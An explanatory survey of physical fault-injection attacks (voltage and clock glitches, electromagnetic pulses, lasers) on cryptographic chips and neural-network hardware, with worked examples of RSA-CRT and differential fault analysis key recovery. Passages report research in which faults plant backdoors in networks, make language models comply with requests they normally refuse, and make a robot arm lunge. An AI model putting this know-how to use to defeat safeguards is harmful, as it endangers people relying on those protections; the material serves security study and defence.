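# Physical fault-injection attacks on AI hardware, compared with fault attacks on cryptographic devices

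## Fault attacks, cryptographic keys and neural-network weights

A fault-injection attack, or fault attack, deliberately disturbs an electronic device so that it stores, reads or computes a wrong value that benefits the attacker. The disturbance can be a dip in the supply voltage, an electromagnetic pulse or a spot of laser light, and the error can be as small as one bit. Cryptographers developed the technique in the 1990s against chips that hold secret keys, such as the chips in bank cards. Since 2018 researchers have also used it on chips that run neural networks, the programs behind image recognition, chatbots and some robots.

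### Injection and exploitation

A fault attack has two steps. Injection causes an error, and exploitation uses the erroneous result, for instance to calculate a key. *A Tutorial on Physical Security and Side-Channel Attacks*, by Koeune and Standaert, describes the same split in the literature. Some papers show how to cause a certain error in a real chip, while others assume the error and work out what an attacker could do with it. This assumption is called the fault model. It states what a fault does to the data or the program, such as flipping a bit, replacing a byte with a random one, or making the processor skip an instruction. A theoretical attack becomes practical only when someone gets a real device to behave as the fault model assumes.

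Fault attacks on cryptography came long before fault attacks on neural networks. According to *Persistent Fault Analysis on Block Ciphers* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2018), Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton proposed the first fault attack in 1996. *The Sorcerer's Apprentice Guide to Fault Attacks* (Bar-El, Choukri and colleagues, 2004) surveyed ways of causing faults in semiconductors, attacks that exploit them, and countermeasures. *DeepLaser* (2018) found only one earlier fault attack on a neural network, which had been simulated in software but not carried out on hardware.

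The difference between simulation and hardware still matters when interpreting the evidence. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) divides the work on neural-network hardware into simulations, prototypes on reprogrammable chips (FPGAs) and tests on finished commercial chips. It warns that fault rates from the prototypes do not translate directly to the commercial chips.

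### Side channels, adversarial inputs and cosmic rays

A side-channel attack is passive, meaning that the attacker measures a device without disturbing it. Running time, power consumption and electromagnetic emissions all vary with what happens inside a chip, and an attacker can often use them to recover the key. Koeune and Standaert note that a smart card cannot detect that someone is timing it. A fault attacker, however, has to push the chip out of its normal operating conditions, and may crash it or set off a sensor.

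An adversarial input is a picture or text that somebody has altered so that a network misclassifies it. The hardware works correctly, and the weakness lies in what the network learned. In a fault attack, the input can be ordinary. Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* that inspecting the inputs finds no trace of an error that arises inside the computation. Tajik and Ganji (2020), in *Artificial Neural Networks and Fault Injection Attacks*, also call adversarial inputs intentional faults, but hardware researchers mostly use the word "fault" only for errors in the chip.

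Faults also occur in chips without an attack. *SoK* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an electronic voting system that counted 4096 extra votes, an error it attributes to a cosmic ray. A single bit flip would explain the number, since a binary counter gains 4096 (2 to the power of 12) when its thirteenth bit changes from 0 to 1. *SoK* traces research on such events to a 1975 paper that reported four upsets in 17 years of satellite operation.

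Accidental and malicious bit flips can look the same inside a chip. Radiation, heat and ageing cause flips at places and times that nobody chose, but an attacker looks for the place and time that best serve the attack, and tries again after a failure. Evidence that a network tolerates random errors is therefore weak evidence that it is secure against attackers. Tajik and Ganji also caution that tolerance to random errors is not a general property of neural networks, because it depends on a network's size, architecture and training.

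### What the two kinds of device hold

The standard cryptographic target is the smart card, which Koeune and Standaert describe as "a computer embedded in a safe". It holds a secret key and computes with it, but outputs only a ciphertext (an encrypted message) or a signature (a number that only the holder of the key could have produced for that message). The key is short, with 16 bytes being enough for AES, the most common cipher. Cryptographers follow Kerckhoffs' principle and design their systems so that only the key has to be secret, which means everything else about the card may be public.

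A device that runs a neural network instead holds weights, the numbers the network has learned. The processor reads them from memory at every inference, that is, every time it computes an answer. A network can have anywhere from thousands to billions of weights. At the small end, *The Weight of a Bit* (Breier, Kučerák and Hou, 2026) describes networks that fit on microcontrollers with a few kilobytes of working memory. *FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) covers some of the larger models that researchers have attacked physically, language models of about a billion weights running on boards of a type common in robotics. At one byte per weight, such a model takes up about a gigabyte.

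An image classifier outputs a class such as "stop sign", a language model outputs text, and a robot controller outputs motor commands.

### One inference, step by step

A network consists of simple units called neurons. Each one multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Activations are the intermediate values that a network's neurons compute for a particular input and pass on. Unlike the weights, they change from one input to the next.

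An invented controller sorts a sensor reading of two numbers into "stop" or "go". It has two neurons in the middle, both with a bias of zero, and its activation function replaces every negative number with zero. Suppose the reading is 2 and 1. Neuron A has the weights 1 and −1, so its sum is 2 − 1 = 1, and its activation is 1. Neuron B has the weights −1 and 1, so its sum is −2 + 1 = −1, and its activation is 0. The score for "stop" is twice A's activation, or 2 × 1 = 2. The score for "go" is twice B's activation plus a bias of 1, or 2 × 0 + 1 = 1. The controller returns the option with the higher score, which is "stop".

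A wrong value can enter at any of these steps:

| Step | Correct value | Example of a fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the weights | B has the weights −1 and 1 | −1 becomes 1 | "go" scores 7 against 2, and the wrong weight stays in memory |
| Read the input | 2 and 1 | 2 becomes 0 | "go" scores 3 against 0 |
| Multiply and add | The sum of A is 1 | The processor skips the first product, so the sum is −1 | "go" scores 1 against 0 |
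| Apply the activation function | B passes on 0 | The processor skips the function, so B passes on −1 | "go" scores −1 against 2, and the answer is still "stop" |
| Choose the output | 2 beats 1 | The processor skips the comparison | The controller returns whichever label the program has as its default |

The fault in the activation function does not change the answer here because it lowers a score that was already below the highest. It might have changed the answer with a different sensor reading. Whether a fault changes the answer depends on the weights, the input and how close the scores were, which is one reason experimenters report success rates over many attempts.

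Large networks repeat the same steps in many layers, and their data travel further. Horvath and colleagues describe the data's path on a board with a graphics processor. The program loads the weights into memory once, typically when it starts. At each inference, every layer reads its own weights from memory and writes its activations back for the next layer to read. A fault can therefore strike an activation on its way to memory or on its way back to the processor.

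Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and they keep the intermediate values of the prompt in memory to avoid recomputing them for each token. An error in those values can affect the whole reply. Robot controllers built on language models reuse intermediate values in the same way when they calculate a series of movements. Horvath and colleagues report that faults made language models comply with requests they would normally refuse, and made a robot arm lunge.

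Small devices usually store each weight in quantised form, as a short integer q = round(r/S) + Z, where r is the original 32-bit real number, S is a scale factor and Z is a fixed offset. With 8-bit integers, the weights take a quarter of the space, and each can have only 256 different values. The program recovers an approximation of r as S × (q − Z), so S and Z must also be in memory.

### How long a fault lasts

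A transient fault affects one operation and leaves the stored data intact. After the skipped product in the table, for example, the controller computes correctly again at the next sensor reading. A persistent fault, such as the changed weight, stays in memory and affects every later computation until the device reloads the data.

Koeune and Standaert distinguish only transient from permanent faults, and by permanent they mean physical damage, such as a cut wire or a memory cell stuck at one value. A persistent fault lies between the two. Bhasin, one of Zhang's co-authors, calls it a hybrid that survives several encryptions and disappears on reboot. Its usual target in a cipher is a table of constants in memory, which the program reads at every encryption. *SPFA* (2021) notes that the attacker need not inject the fault while the chip is encrypting, and that a restart restores the original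 behaviour, so the victim may never learn of the attack.

The effect of a wrong bit depends largely on where it is stored. Breier and Hou (2022), in *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?*, give a rough ordering: an error in a register, the processor's scratch space, has a very short effect; one in working memory generally lasts longer; and one in flash memory alters the program itself. Flash keeps its contents without power, so a restart alone would not remove that error.

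A fault can outlast the disturbance that causes it. An electromagnetic pulse ends almost immediately, but if it corrupts a weight being loaded into memory, the network computes every later output with the wrong value. Neural networks are convenient targets for persistent faults because their weights play the same role as a cipher's lookup table and occupy far more memory.

### What attackers want

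The main goal of a fault attack on a cryptographic device is to reveal a secret. The attacker calculates the key from faulty outputs and can then build a pirated device that can do everything the original can. Another goal is to bypass a check. *DeepLaser* gives the example of a smart card that compares the PIN a user types with the stored one. If a fault makes the processor skip the comparison, the card accepts any PIN. Liu and colleagues add the example of secure boot, which blocks software that the device's maker has not approved. An AI device may contain the same checks, which attackers can also target.

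The simplest goal of an attack on a neural network is to degrade it, so that it gives wrong answers or none. Redirecting it is harder, because the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. Hommes and colleagues give the example of a car whose camera either misses a stop sign or misreads it as a speed limit of the attacker's choosing. A backdoor is a form of redirection in which hidden behaviour appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger is normally a pattern in the input, but Hommes and colleagues used a fault instead.

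The attacker may also want to copy the model by working out its weights from how faults change its outputs. A company's trained network can be worth stealing, and Tajik and Ganji observe that anyone who buys a self-driving car gets the chip with the network inside and unlimited time to examine it. They also list training data as a possible target, such as the fingerprints or faces that a phone stores to recognise its owner.

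Most experiments so far have pursued the easier goals. Hommes and colleagues list 18 physical fault attacks on neural networks, including their own. Fifteen aimed to cause misclassification, two to copy the model and one, theirs, to insert a backdoor. They consider none of the fifteen fully targeted, though they qualify that judgment for two. Because the table is meant to distinguish their own attack from the others, its judgments of the other attacks deserve some caution, but the count of goals is clear. Thirteen of the 18 attacks were on microcontrollers, and none was on a graphics processor.

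### How attackers reach the device

Most fault attacks assume that the attacker holds the device, and the attacker is often its owner. Koeune and Standaert mention the pay-TV decoder, whose owner would like to watch without paying. Similarly, the owner of a device with a language model might want to get around the model's refusals. An attacker who holds the device can open the case, repeat a failed attempt and restart the device as often as necessary.

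Attacks are harder when the attacker has the device only briefly. Koeune and Standaert give the example of an attacker who steals an employee's badge over the lunch break, attacks it and returns it before anyone notices it is missing. That brief access may be enough to steal a key, since the attacker leaves with the secret. An attacker who wants a network to misbehave later needs a persistent fault, or a way to cause another at the right time. In *Practical, Low-Cost Fault Injection Attacks on Personal Smart Devices*, Delarea and Oren (2022) propose getting round this problem by hiding a fault-injection circuit in a replacement part, such as a phone's touch screen, which the victim then has fitted.

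The remaining form of access needs no physical contact. Cloud companies rent out the same chip to several customers, and Tajik and Ganji describe how one customer's program can disturb another's through the memory or power supply they share. The best-known method is Rowhammer, which flips bits in a row of memory by repeatedly activating nearby rows. Software can also misuse a processor's voltage and clock-speed controls. Breier and Hou found that, of the techniques they compared, only Rowhammer and voltage or clock manipulation work at a distance. Lasers and electromagnetic pulses need equipment next to the chip.

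## How a physical disturbance becomes a wrong bit

Voltage and clock glitches both cause errors by making the chip store a result before the calculation has finished. An electromagnetic pulse can do this too, or it can disturb the storing itself. A laser creates an electric current inside a few transistors.

### The timing condition

Most digital chips work in steps timed by a clock signal. Between steps, registers hold the data in flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. When the clock signal rises, the registers send their bits into the logic gates that do the calculating. At the next rise, another set of registers stores whatever has arrived at its inputs.

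Zussa, Dutertre and colleagues (2013), in *Power supply glitch induced faults on FPGA*, give the condition for this to work. Apart from a small correction for clock signals that reach different registers at slightly different times, it is:

register delay + logic delay + setup time < clock period

The register delay is the time a register takes to put its bit on its output. The logic delay is the time a signal takes to travel the slowest route through the gates, called the critical path. The setup time is how long a bit must be steady at a register's input before the clock rises.

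In a circuit with a clock period of 10 nanoseconds (ns), the logic might take 7.5 ns, and the register delay and setup time 0.5 ns each. The total is 8.5 ns, which leaves 1.5 ns to spare. If a drop in voltage slows the logic by 30%, the logic takes 9.75 ns and the total rises to 10.75 ns. The result now reaches the next register 10.25 ns after the cycle began, which is 0.25 ns after that register stored its input. The register captures an outdated or half-finished value, and the next step computes with it.

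A slightly smaller delay has a less predictable effect. If the logic slows by 25%, the result arrives just before the clock rises, but too late to be steady for the full setup time. The flip-flop may then settle on either 0 or 1, which is called metastability. Liu and colleagues compare it to a ball on top of a hill, which may roll down either side. In this example, a slowdown of less than 20% causes no error.

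### Voltage glitches

A gate changes its output by charging or discharging the wire behind it through a transistor. At a lower supply voltage, the transistor passes less current and the charging takes longer. For an inverter, the simplest gate, Zussa and colleagues give this approximation of the delay:

t = C / (k(V − Vₜ)) × [2Vₜ / (V − Vₜ) + ln(3 − 4Vₜ / V)]

Here V is the supply voltage, Vₜ is the threshold voltage at which the transistor starts to conduct, C is the capacitance the gate has to charge, and k is a constant of the transistor. If the supply is 1.2 volts and the threshold is 0.4 volts, a drop in the supply to 1.06 volts, about 12%, makes the gate 29% slower. A fairly small dip is thus enough to cause the error in the example.

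Engineers had long assumed that voltage glitches work by breaking the timing condition, but Zussa and colleagues found no earlier experimental proof. They tested the assumption on a reprogrammable chip running AES, with each of the ten encryption rounds taking one clock cycle. Shortening a clock cycle can cause only timing errors, so they compared the wrong bits produced by clock glitches with those produced by voltage glitches, using the same data for both.

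In 140 rounds, 70% of the faults from voltage glitches were identical to those from clock glitches. Another 10% came from the second-slowest path through the logic, and 20% appeared in a round next to the intended one. The paper's abstract overstates this result by calling the two kinds of fault identical, and Liu and colleagues repeat the claim. The other 30% still fit the timing explanation. The wiring that carries power into a chip smooths out a short dip and spreads it over several cycles. If the intended round has a short critical path, it may compute correctly while a neighbouring round with a longer one fails.

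Raising the voltage can also cause faults. *Analysis of the fault injection mechanism* points out that a missed setup time is inconsistent with a higher voltage, which should make the logic faster. Liu and colleagues explain that a sudden rise makes the supply oscillate, so the voltage briefly drops below its normal level. The effect is not easy to produce, and Zussa and colleagues got no faults when they tried it on their board.

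### Clock glitches

A clock glitch gives the logic less time to finish without changing its speed. In the example above, shortening one cycle from 10 ns to 8 ns would have the same kind of effect as the voltage drop, because the logic still needs 8.5 ns.

Agoyan, Dutertre and colleagues (2010), in *When Clocks Fail*, shortened one 10 ns clock cycle of an AES chip in very small steps. In one series, the first wrong bit appeared at about 7.6 ns, and the last of the 16 bytes failed at 5.8 ns. In 14 of the bytes, the first error was a single wrong bit, and further shortening generally added more. Each bit depends on its own path through the logic, and the bits with the slowest paths fail first. The delays also depend on the data, so a different plaintext produced errors in different places. The attacker could therefore control roughly how many bits went wrong, but the circuit and the data determined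 which ones.

*Low Cost Attacks on Tamper Resistant Devices* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1997) credits clock glitches to pay-TV card hackers, who replaced one pulse of the card's clock with one or more much faster ones. Some signals inside the card arrived in time and others did not, so the processor executed a wrong instruction. One target was a loop that sends a few bytes of memory to the card reader and counts down how many are left. If the glitch disables the countdown, the card sends its entire memory.

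This attack needs a chip that takes its clock signal from outside, as smart cards commonly do. Breier and Hou note that an attacker cannot supply a bad clock signal to a chip that generates its own.

### Electromagnetic pulses

In electromagnetic fault injection (EMFI), the attacker sends a short pulse of current through a small coil held close to the chip. The changing magnetic field induces voltages in the chip's wiring, mostly near the coil. If these lower the local supply voltage, the logic there slows and its result arrives too late, as in a voltage glitch, causing a timing fault. In a sampling fault, the correct bit arrives in time, but the pulse disturbs the flip-flop as it stores the bit.

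Researchers have disagreed over whether EMFI causes timing faults or sampling faults. Nabhan, Dutertre and colleagues found both on the same chip in *Highlighting Two EM Fault Models while Analyzing a Digital Sensor Limitations* (2023). They placed 16 sensors designed to detect sampling faults in an AES circuit and ran it at different speeds. Up to 140 megahertz (million cycles a second), the sensors detected every fault. From 150 megahertz they missed some, and at 200 megahertz, close to the chip's maximum, they missed most. The pulse strength needed to cause a fault also fell by about a quarter over that range. A faster clock leaves less time to spare, so both results would be expected if timing faults were becoming dominant.

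Nabhan and colleagues think the mechanisms are still not fully understood. *Characterizing and Modeling Synchronous Clock-Glitch Fault Injection* examines another possibility, that the pulse creates a clock glitch in the network that distributes the clock signal. This kind of glitch could occur even if the clock is generated inside the chip.

### Lasers

Light can free electrons in silicon, leaving positively charged gaps, or holes. In a powered chip, electric fields inside the transistors pull the electrons and holes apart before they can recombine. The moving charges form a photocurrent, and a transistor that should block current conducts briefly.

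Skorobogatov and Anderson published the first optical fault-injection attack in *Optical Fault Induction Attacks* (2002). Their target was a microcontroller with 68 bytes of SRAM, a type of memory that stores each bit in a small loop of transistors. The loop has two stable states, one for 0 and one for 1, and each half keeps the other in its current state. If light makes the right transistor conduct, the loop switches to the other state and stays there.

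The researchers had no suitable laser, so they taped a $30 second-hand camera flash to a microscope and narrowed the beam with aluminium foil. This let them change any single bit in the memory. Light on one part of a cell set its bit to 0, and light on another part set it to 1, whatever its previous value. By exposing one cell after another, they also worked out which physical cell belonged to which memory address.

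The result answered an objection that Anderson had made earlier. In 1997, he and Kuhn argued that attacks assuming single wrong bits in a cipher's data were unproven, because nobody had shown how to cause such errors in a real device. They thought a random bit error would more likely crash the processor.

Skorobogatov and Anderson called their method semi-invasive because the attacker has to open the package but leaves the protective layer on the chip's surface intact. Today's attackers usually shine infrared light through the back of the chip. Breier and Hou explain that the components are shielded from the front, and that the attacker may have to grind the silicon thinner to let enough light through.

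### Flash memory with the power on and off

Flash memory stores each bit as an electric charge on a floating gate, a conductor surrounded by insulation. To read a cell, the chip applies a voltage and compares the current through the cell with a reference current. A charged cell passes little current and is usually read as 0, while a discharged cell passes more and is read as 1.

A laser pulse during a read adds a photocurrent. If this raises the total current above the reference current, the chip reads a stored 0 as a 1. The charge on the floating gate doesn't change, so the next read is correct. In *Laser-induced Single-bit Faults in Flash Memory* (2018), Colombier, Menu and colleagues demonstrated such faults on a 32-bit microcontroller as the processor fetched instructions, without altering the stored program.

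One wrong bit can change an instruction in several ways. In one case, Colombier and colleagues used a laser to change one bit of an instruction that puts 0 into register R0. Depending on which bit the laser changed, the processor put 4 into R0, put 0 into register R1 instead, or wrote only to the upper half of R0.

In *Switching Off your Device Does Not Protect Against Fault Attacks* (2024), Grandamme, Tissot and colleagues aimed a laser at the Flash memory of an unpowered microcontroller. They attribute the resulting faults to heat, which gives the electrons on a floating gate enough energy to escape. A photocurrent cannot explain the faults, because the freed charges recombine at once without the electric fields of a powered chip. Skorobogatov had already erased memory cells by laser heating in 2009, but Grandamme and colleagues did it on an unpowered chip, aiming to exploit the fault once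 the chip was running again.

In both experiments the laser could turn a 0 into a 1 but not the reverse. The consequences differ, however:

| | Laser while the chip reads | Laser with the power off |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Photocurrent | Heat |
| Stored value | Unchanged | Changed until someone rewrites the memory |
| Timing | The pulse must coincide with the reading | No timing needed |
| Speed | One pulse | A long series of pulses at each position |
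| Sensors on the chip | Can react | Have no power |

The heated spot was several times wider than a memory cell. In a memory filled with zeros, it changed 2.2 bits on average, always in neighbouring cells, and a third of the faults affected a single bit. Grandamme and colleagues expect fewer wrong bits in a real program, where about half the bits are already 1. An attacker also has to know where in the memory the target lies, which the researchers worked out on a second chip of the same model. The method matters for AI because a microcontroller typically keeps neural network weights in Flash, alongside the program.

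### Fault models

People who design attacks or protections against them usually work with a fault model rather than calculating photocurrents and gate delays. The table shows the effect of four common models on the number 5, which is 00000101 as an 8-bit signed integer. In this format, the first bit counts as −128 when it is 1.

| Fault model | Definition | Effect on the number 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bit flip | A bit changes to its opposite, whether it was 0 or 1 | Flipping the first bit gives 10000101, or −123 |
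| Bit-set | A 0 becomes 1, and a 1 stays 1 | Setting the first bit gives −123; setting the last changes nothing |
| Random block | A group of neighbouring bits, such as a byte or a 32-bit word, takes an unpredictable value | Any number from −128 to 127 |
| Instruction skip | The processor fails to carry out an instruction | If the instruction was to load the 5, the program continues with the old value in the register |

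A bit-set changes a 0 to 1, and a bit-reset changes a 1 to 0. Breier and Hou define bit flips and bit-sets more strictly, requiring that the attacker can choose the bit, which excludes many clock glitches that change a single bit. Their version of a random block is a random byte. They consider it the least demanding model that still allows differential fault analysis, which recovers a key by comparing correct and faulty outputs.

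The same physical event can fit more than one fault model. When the laser changed a stored 0 to a 1 on its way to the processor, the fault was a bit-set. But if the altered instruction writes to R1 instead of R0, R0 keeps its old value, as if the processor had skipped the instruction. This is often called a "skip", although the processor does execute an instruction, just not the one the program needed. The model can also depend on the strength of a glitch, since a weak glitch can change a single bit while a strong one can scramble a byte or more.

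### Precision and cost

Breier and Hou's 2022 review and the 2025 survey by Liu and colleagues rank the methods similarly on cost and precision. Glitches are cheap to produce and affect the whole chip, lasers are precise and usually expensive, and electromagnetic pulses are in between on both.

| Method | Precision in space | Precision in time | Open the package? | Equipment cost in US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
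| Voltage glitch | Whole chip; the slowest paths fail first | May spill into neighbouring cycles | No, but needs access to the power line | About 30 (Breier and Hou); 50 to 600 (Liu and colleagues, with clock glitches) |
| Clock glitch | Whole chip; the slowest paths fail first | One chosen cycle | No, but needs an external clock | Under 130 (Breier and Hou) |
| Electromagnetic pulse | The area near the coil | One chosen cycle | Not with ordinary plastic packages | A few hundred to about 30,000 (Breier and Hou); 4,000 to over 10,000 (Liu and colleagues) |
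| Laser | Down to a single bit | One chosen cycle | Yes | Under 500 to about 100,000 (Breier and Hou); 500 to over 50,000 (Liu and colleagues) |

These costs are rough. Breier and Hou price a complete laser set-up at under $50,000 in one place and around $100,000 in another. The lowest figures are for equipment that researchers built themselves and exclude the labour of preparing the chip and finding settings that work. Researchers have also used a focused X-ray beam to alter a single transistor without removing the package, but Breier and Hou estimate that such equipment costs millions of dollars.

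Liu and colleagues also list success rates of 1.4% for glitches, about 2% for electromagnetic pulses and nearly 100% for lasers. Each rate comes from a single experiment with its own target and definition of success, so the rates are a poor basis for comparing methods. In the same survey, they mention precisely timed clock glitches that worked every time. A low success rate also matters little if the attacker can keep retrying.

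### What is harder on modern chips

Many of these experiments used small, simple or old chips. Colombier and colleagues warn that experience with 8-bit processors may not apply to more advanced designs, and that attacks are already becoming harder on 32-bit microcontrollers. Phone and graphics processors are far more complex than either.

Smaller transistors are harder to target individually with a laser. An infrared laser spot cannot be much smaller than a micrometre, and a spot that size covers several transistors on a recent chip. Liu and colleagues report that lasers can still change individual bits on chips with 90- and 45-nanometre technology, though with some limitations at 45 nanometres. Grandamme and colleagues cite laser experiments down to 28 nanometres, but graphics processors moved to smaller transistors years ago. Smaller transistors also need less energy to disturb, as Skorobogatov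 and Anderson pointed out, so causing some kind of error becomes easier even though aiming becomes harder.

Caches, small fast memories that keep copies of recently used data, make the effect of a fault harder to predict. A processor may use a correct copy from its cache while the attacker disturbs main memory. But if a wrong value gets into the cache, the processor may reuse it many times before replacing it.

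Timing is also less regular than on a smart card. A modern processor changes its clock speed with load and temperature, reorders instructions and switches between programs. The operation the attacker wants to disturb may therefore come at a slightly different moment on each run, so a glitch lasting a few nanoseconds will often miss it.

Packaging can be an obstacle too. Many phones have the memory chip stacked on top of the processor, between it and the attacker's coil or laser. Removing the memory chip would leave the device without its working memory. Large processors often have a metal heat spreader over the silicon, and an attacker who takes it off has to cool the chip some other way.

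Most of these obstacles affect methods that depend on aiming. An attacker using a voltage glitch still has to time it correctly, but does not have to open the package or find a particular transistor. Breier and Hou cite voltage attacks on the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors, which are meant to keep data safe even from the computer's owner. Both attacks used a circuit board that costs about $30.

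## How a faulty computation reveals a cryptographic key

An attacker can observe only what the device does after a fault, not the wrong bit inside the chip. The device may output a wrong signature or ciphertext, report an error, or continue normally, and any of these can reveal a key.

### RSA signatures computed in two halves

RSA is a widely used system for digital signatures. The owner of an RSA key chooses two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n together with a number e. From p and q the owner also calculates a secret number d. To sign a message m, which for this purpose is a number smaller than n, the device computes

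S = mᵈ mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Anyone can check the signature, because Sᵉ mod n gives m again. Calculating d is easy for someone who knows p and q, but there is no known practical way to find two large primes from their product on an ordinary computer. An attacker who learns either prime has the key.

Most devices compute the signature once modulo p and once modulo q, then combine the two results with the Chinese remainder theorem (CRT), by which the two remainders uniquely determine a number below n. Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton (2001), in *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations*, estimate that this is four times faster than computing the signature directly. This method also makes the attack they announced in 1996 easy.

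With p = 11, q = 13 and e = 7, n is 143 and d is 103. For the message 9, the half modulo 11 is 9¹⁰³ mod 11 = 3, and the half modulo 13 is 9¹⁰³ mod 13 = 9. The signature is 113, the only number below 143 with those two remainders.

Suppose a fault flips the last bit of the second half, so that 9 (1001 in binary) becomes 8 (1000). The device combines 3 and 8 and outputs 47, which is still correct modulo 11 but wrong modulo 13. The difference between the two signatures, 113 − 47 = 66, is therefore a multiple of 11 but not of 13, and the greatest common divisor of 66 and 143 is 11. Computers find greatest common divisors quickly even for numbers with hundreds of digits.

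Arjen Lenstra noticed that the attacker doesn't need the correct signature. Checking the faulty one gives 47⁷ mod 143 = 31, where a correct one would have given 9. The two results agree modulo 11 but differ modulo 13, so gcd(31 − 9, 143) = gcd(22, 143) = 11. Dividing 143 by 11 gives the other prime, 13, and the attacker can then compute d from the two primes.

The attack works with any kind or number of errors, as long as they all fall in one half of the computation. If both halves are wrong, the greatest common divisor is normally 1 and the attacker has to try again. Lenstra's version also requires the attacker to know the exact number the device signed. In practice, messages are hashed and padded to a standard length before signing. PKCS #1 version 1.5, an older padding format that is still common, contains nothing random, so anyone who knows the message can work out the number.

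Boneh and colleagues called their attacks theoretical and thought that the sensors in smart cards would probably make useful faults not worth producing. Anderson and Kuhn had been much less reassuring in *Improved Differential Fault Analysis* in 1996. A card spends most of its time on the two halves of the calculation, so a glitch at almost any moment will work. They described how a criminal shop's payment terminal could glitch the customer's card, factor n, work out the correct signature and send it to the bank during a single purchase, without the customer or the bank noticing.

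A device that computes mᵈ directly is harder to attack. It goes through the binary digits of d one at a time and multiplies a running result by some power of m wherever the digit is 1. In the algorithm that Boneh and colleagues attack, which starts with the lowest digit, flipping bit b of the running result adds or subtracts 2ᵇ. The remaining steps then multiply that error, so the faulty signature is

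S ± 2ᵇ × mʷ

where w is the part of d that the device had not yet processed. The attacker guesses the top few digits of d, and tests whether removing the corresponding error turns one of the faulty signatures into a valid one. A match confirms the guess, and signatures with earlier faults reveal the next digits. For a 1024-bit n, this takes about 1,000 faulty signatures, each with a single flipped bit.

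### Differential fault analysis

The RSA attack depends on the arithmetic of prime numbers, which ciphers such as DES and AES do not use. These ciphers scramble a block of data in a series of rounds. Each round mixes in some key material and replaces small groups of bits using lookup tables called S-boxes. The mixing is usually an XOR, written ⊕, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. XORing a number with the same value twice restores the original number.

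Differential fault analysis (DFA) compares a correct and a faulty encryption of the same plaintext. An invented cipher with three-bit values shows how. It ends with this S-box:

| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 5 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 7 |

The chip XORs the S-box output with a secret key, 3, and releases the result. For one plaintext, the S-box input is 6, so the S-box returns 2 and the chip releases 2 ⊕ 3 = 1. The attacker then repeats the encryption with a fault that flips the last bit of the S-box input, changing 6 to 7. The S-box now returns 7, and the chip releases 7 ⊕ 3 = 4.

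The attacker sees only the 1 and the 4, but knows the S-box and which bit the fault flips. That is enough to test every possible key by working backwards:

| Key guess | S-box outputs, correct and faulty | S-box inputs | Differ only in the last bit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 4 | 3 and 1 | No |
| 1 | 0 and 5 | 4 and 0 | No |
| 2 | 3 and 6 | 5 and 2 | No |
| 3 | 2 and 7 | 6 and 7 | Yes |
| 4 | 5 and 0 | 0 and 4 | No |
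| 5 | 4 and 1 | 1 and 3 | No |
| 6 | 7 and 2 | 7 and 6 | Yes |
| 7 | 6 and 3 | 2 and 5 | No |

Only 3 and 6 remain as candidates for the key. Suppose a second plaintext gives 5 without the fault and 2 with it. The same test leaves 3 and 4, so the key must be 3. The AES S-box works on bytes, and one pair of correct and faulty outputs reduces the 256 candidates for a key byte to two, or occasionally four. An attacker who doesn't know which of the eight bits flipped is left with more candidates and needs more pairs.

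Biham and Shamir (1996) introduced differential fault analysis (DFA) in *A New Cryptanalytic Attack on DES*, a few weeks after the RSA attack was announced. They assumed that radiation or a similar disturbance flips one random bit in one of the 16 rounds of DES, and that the attacker controls neither the bit nor the round. The attacker doesn't need to know the plaintext, but must be able to encrypt it again without the fault.

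The pattern of differences shows which round the fault hit. If a bit flips in the right half of the data in round 16, one bit changes in the right half of the output, and the only other changes come from the one or two S-boxes that use this bit. For each of those S-boxes, about four of the 64 possible values for its six key bits are consistent with the observed differences. Faults in rounds 14 and 15 are also useful because they affect more S-boxes in the last round, but the attacker must then consider several possible errors.

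In simulation on a personal computer, Biham and Shamir recovered the whole key of DES's last round from fewer than 200 ciphertexts. This gave them 48 of the 56 key bits, leaving only 256 possibilities for the other eight. Essentially the same attack breaks Triple DES, which has a 168-bit key, because an attacker who has the last round's key can undo that round and start on the one before it.

Anderson and Kuhn doubted at the time that single-bit errors were practical, and proposed instead using the instruction skips that pay-TV hackers were already producing with clock glitches. If the processor skips the XOR that mixes one byte of key into one of the last two rounds, the outputs of two or three S-boxes change, which reveals about five of the byte's eight key bits. Eight faulty ciphertexts and one correct one give about 40 bits of the key. The remaining 16 bits have about 65,000 possible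 values, which a computer can try almost at once.

The attack needs fewer ciphertexts, but the attacker has to disrupt the right instruction. Anderson and Kuhn thought this was realistic because card makers sold development kits with full documentation and sample cards for a few thousand dollars. In their 1997 paper, they also suggested glitching the counter that controls the number of rounds. If DES stops after one or two rounds, the attacker can recover the key almost directly.

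The camera-flash experiment of 2002 settled the doubt about single-bit errors. Hemme, who worked for the smart-card maker Giesecke & Devrient, later attacked DES on a real card using one-bit errors in the second and third rounds. He recovered the full first-round key within a few hours. It is unusual to attack early rounds, because an error there normally spreads over the whole block before the encryption ends.

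Cryptographers adapted DFA to AES soon after AES was chosen in 2000 to succeed DES. One early attack needed ten faulty ciphertexts and a few minutes of computing, and later ones needed a single fault. *DFA on AES* mentions that smart card testers were already using the method frequently.

### Changing a table in the cipher

Persistent faults in a cipher usually target its stored S-boxes. Anderson and Kuhn proposed an extreme version of this attack for cards that keep the DES S-boxes in read-only memory. The attacker finds the tables under a microscope and overwrites them with a laser cutter so that all their bits are equal. The S-boxes are the only part of DES that is not linear, so overwriting them reduces the cipher to a set of simple equations, which the attacker can solve from one plaintext and its ciphertext.

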